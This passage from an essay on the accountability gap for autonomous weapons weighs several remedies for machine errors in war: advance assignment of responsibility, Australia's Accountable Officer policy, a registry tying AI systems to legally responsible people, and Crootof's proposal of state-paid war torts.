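Sparrow later looked for another basis for his objection. *Robots and respect* (2016) reviews several criticisms of autonomous weapons and provisionally concludes that they don't rule out using the weapons in constrained roles against particular kinds of target. It then considers whether such weapons fail to respect the people they kill. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Seumas Miller (2025) considers the gap in terms of collective moral responsibility. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans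 out of the loop but allow some that humans supervise, under restrictive conditions. Those conditions matter a great deal because the Patriot crews were also supervising their system.

### Naming someone in advance

Another approach is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for a machine's actions, even without any other causal link to them. In return for the prestige of a high office, the person would give up some freedom to events they could not predict.

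Australia has adopted a more modest version. According to Blycha and colleagues, its defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for the actions and outcomes of each function that uses AI. The department must document each delegation of authority and each transfer of accountability. Blycha and colleagues want to go further with a registry that ties every AI system to a legally responsible person. They are promoting their own design, which still needs practical testing.

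Naming a responsible officer gives investigators someone to question and makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else did the checking. The officer might reasonably have to explain the error in public, or resign. But agreeing to be responsible doesn't establish the mental element of a crime. If the officer didn't know that the car would hit a bus, having signed a form or an advance control directive doesn't change that. Sending the officer to prison anyway would punish someone who had committed no crime, just to satisfy the demand for a culprit.

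### Making the state pay without proof of a crime

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in her 2016 article *War Torts*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays damages instead of going to prison. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She wants states to be accountable for such serious violations and pay for the harm, whether or not any individual committed a crime.

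This fits the five errors better than criminal law does. The family in the wrong house would not need to prove what the operator was thinking, and the operator would not have to go to prison for a typing mistake. The cost would fall on the state, which chose the weapon, tested it, trained the crew and set the rules for its use.

Making states pay for every wrong strike could also change how armies behave. A state would have a financial reason to find out where the enemy's trucks were before sending the car, even when a prosecutor could not prove a crime.

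Existing law makes states responsible for violations, so the proposal would make the most difference when a state now pleads a reasonable mistake, which is also when states are least likely to accept it. A government might ask why it should pay for a machine's error when it owes nothing for the same error by a careful soldier. One answer is that the state chose to use a machine whose errors it could measure in advance, and it shouldn't leave strangers to bear the resulting losses.

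Compensation also has limits. A rich state could treat it as a running expense, and money doesn't express condemnation as a conviction does. Criminal law would still be necessary for commanders who give an order knowing it will kill far too many civilians. Claims would also need a court or commission with the power to hear them, and states that reject binding limits on the weapons may be equally unwilling to accept binding judgments about the damage.
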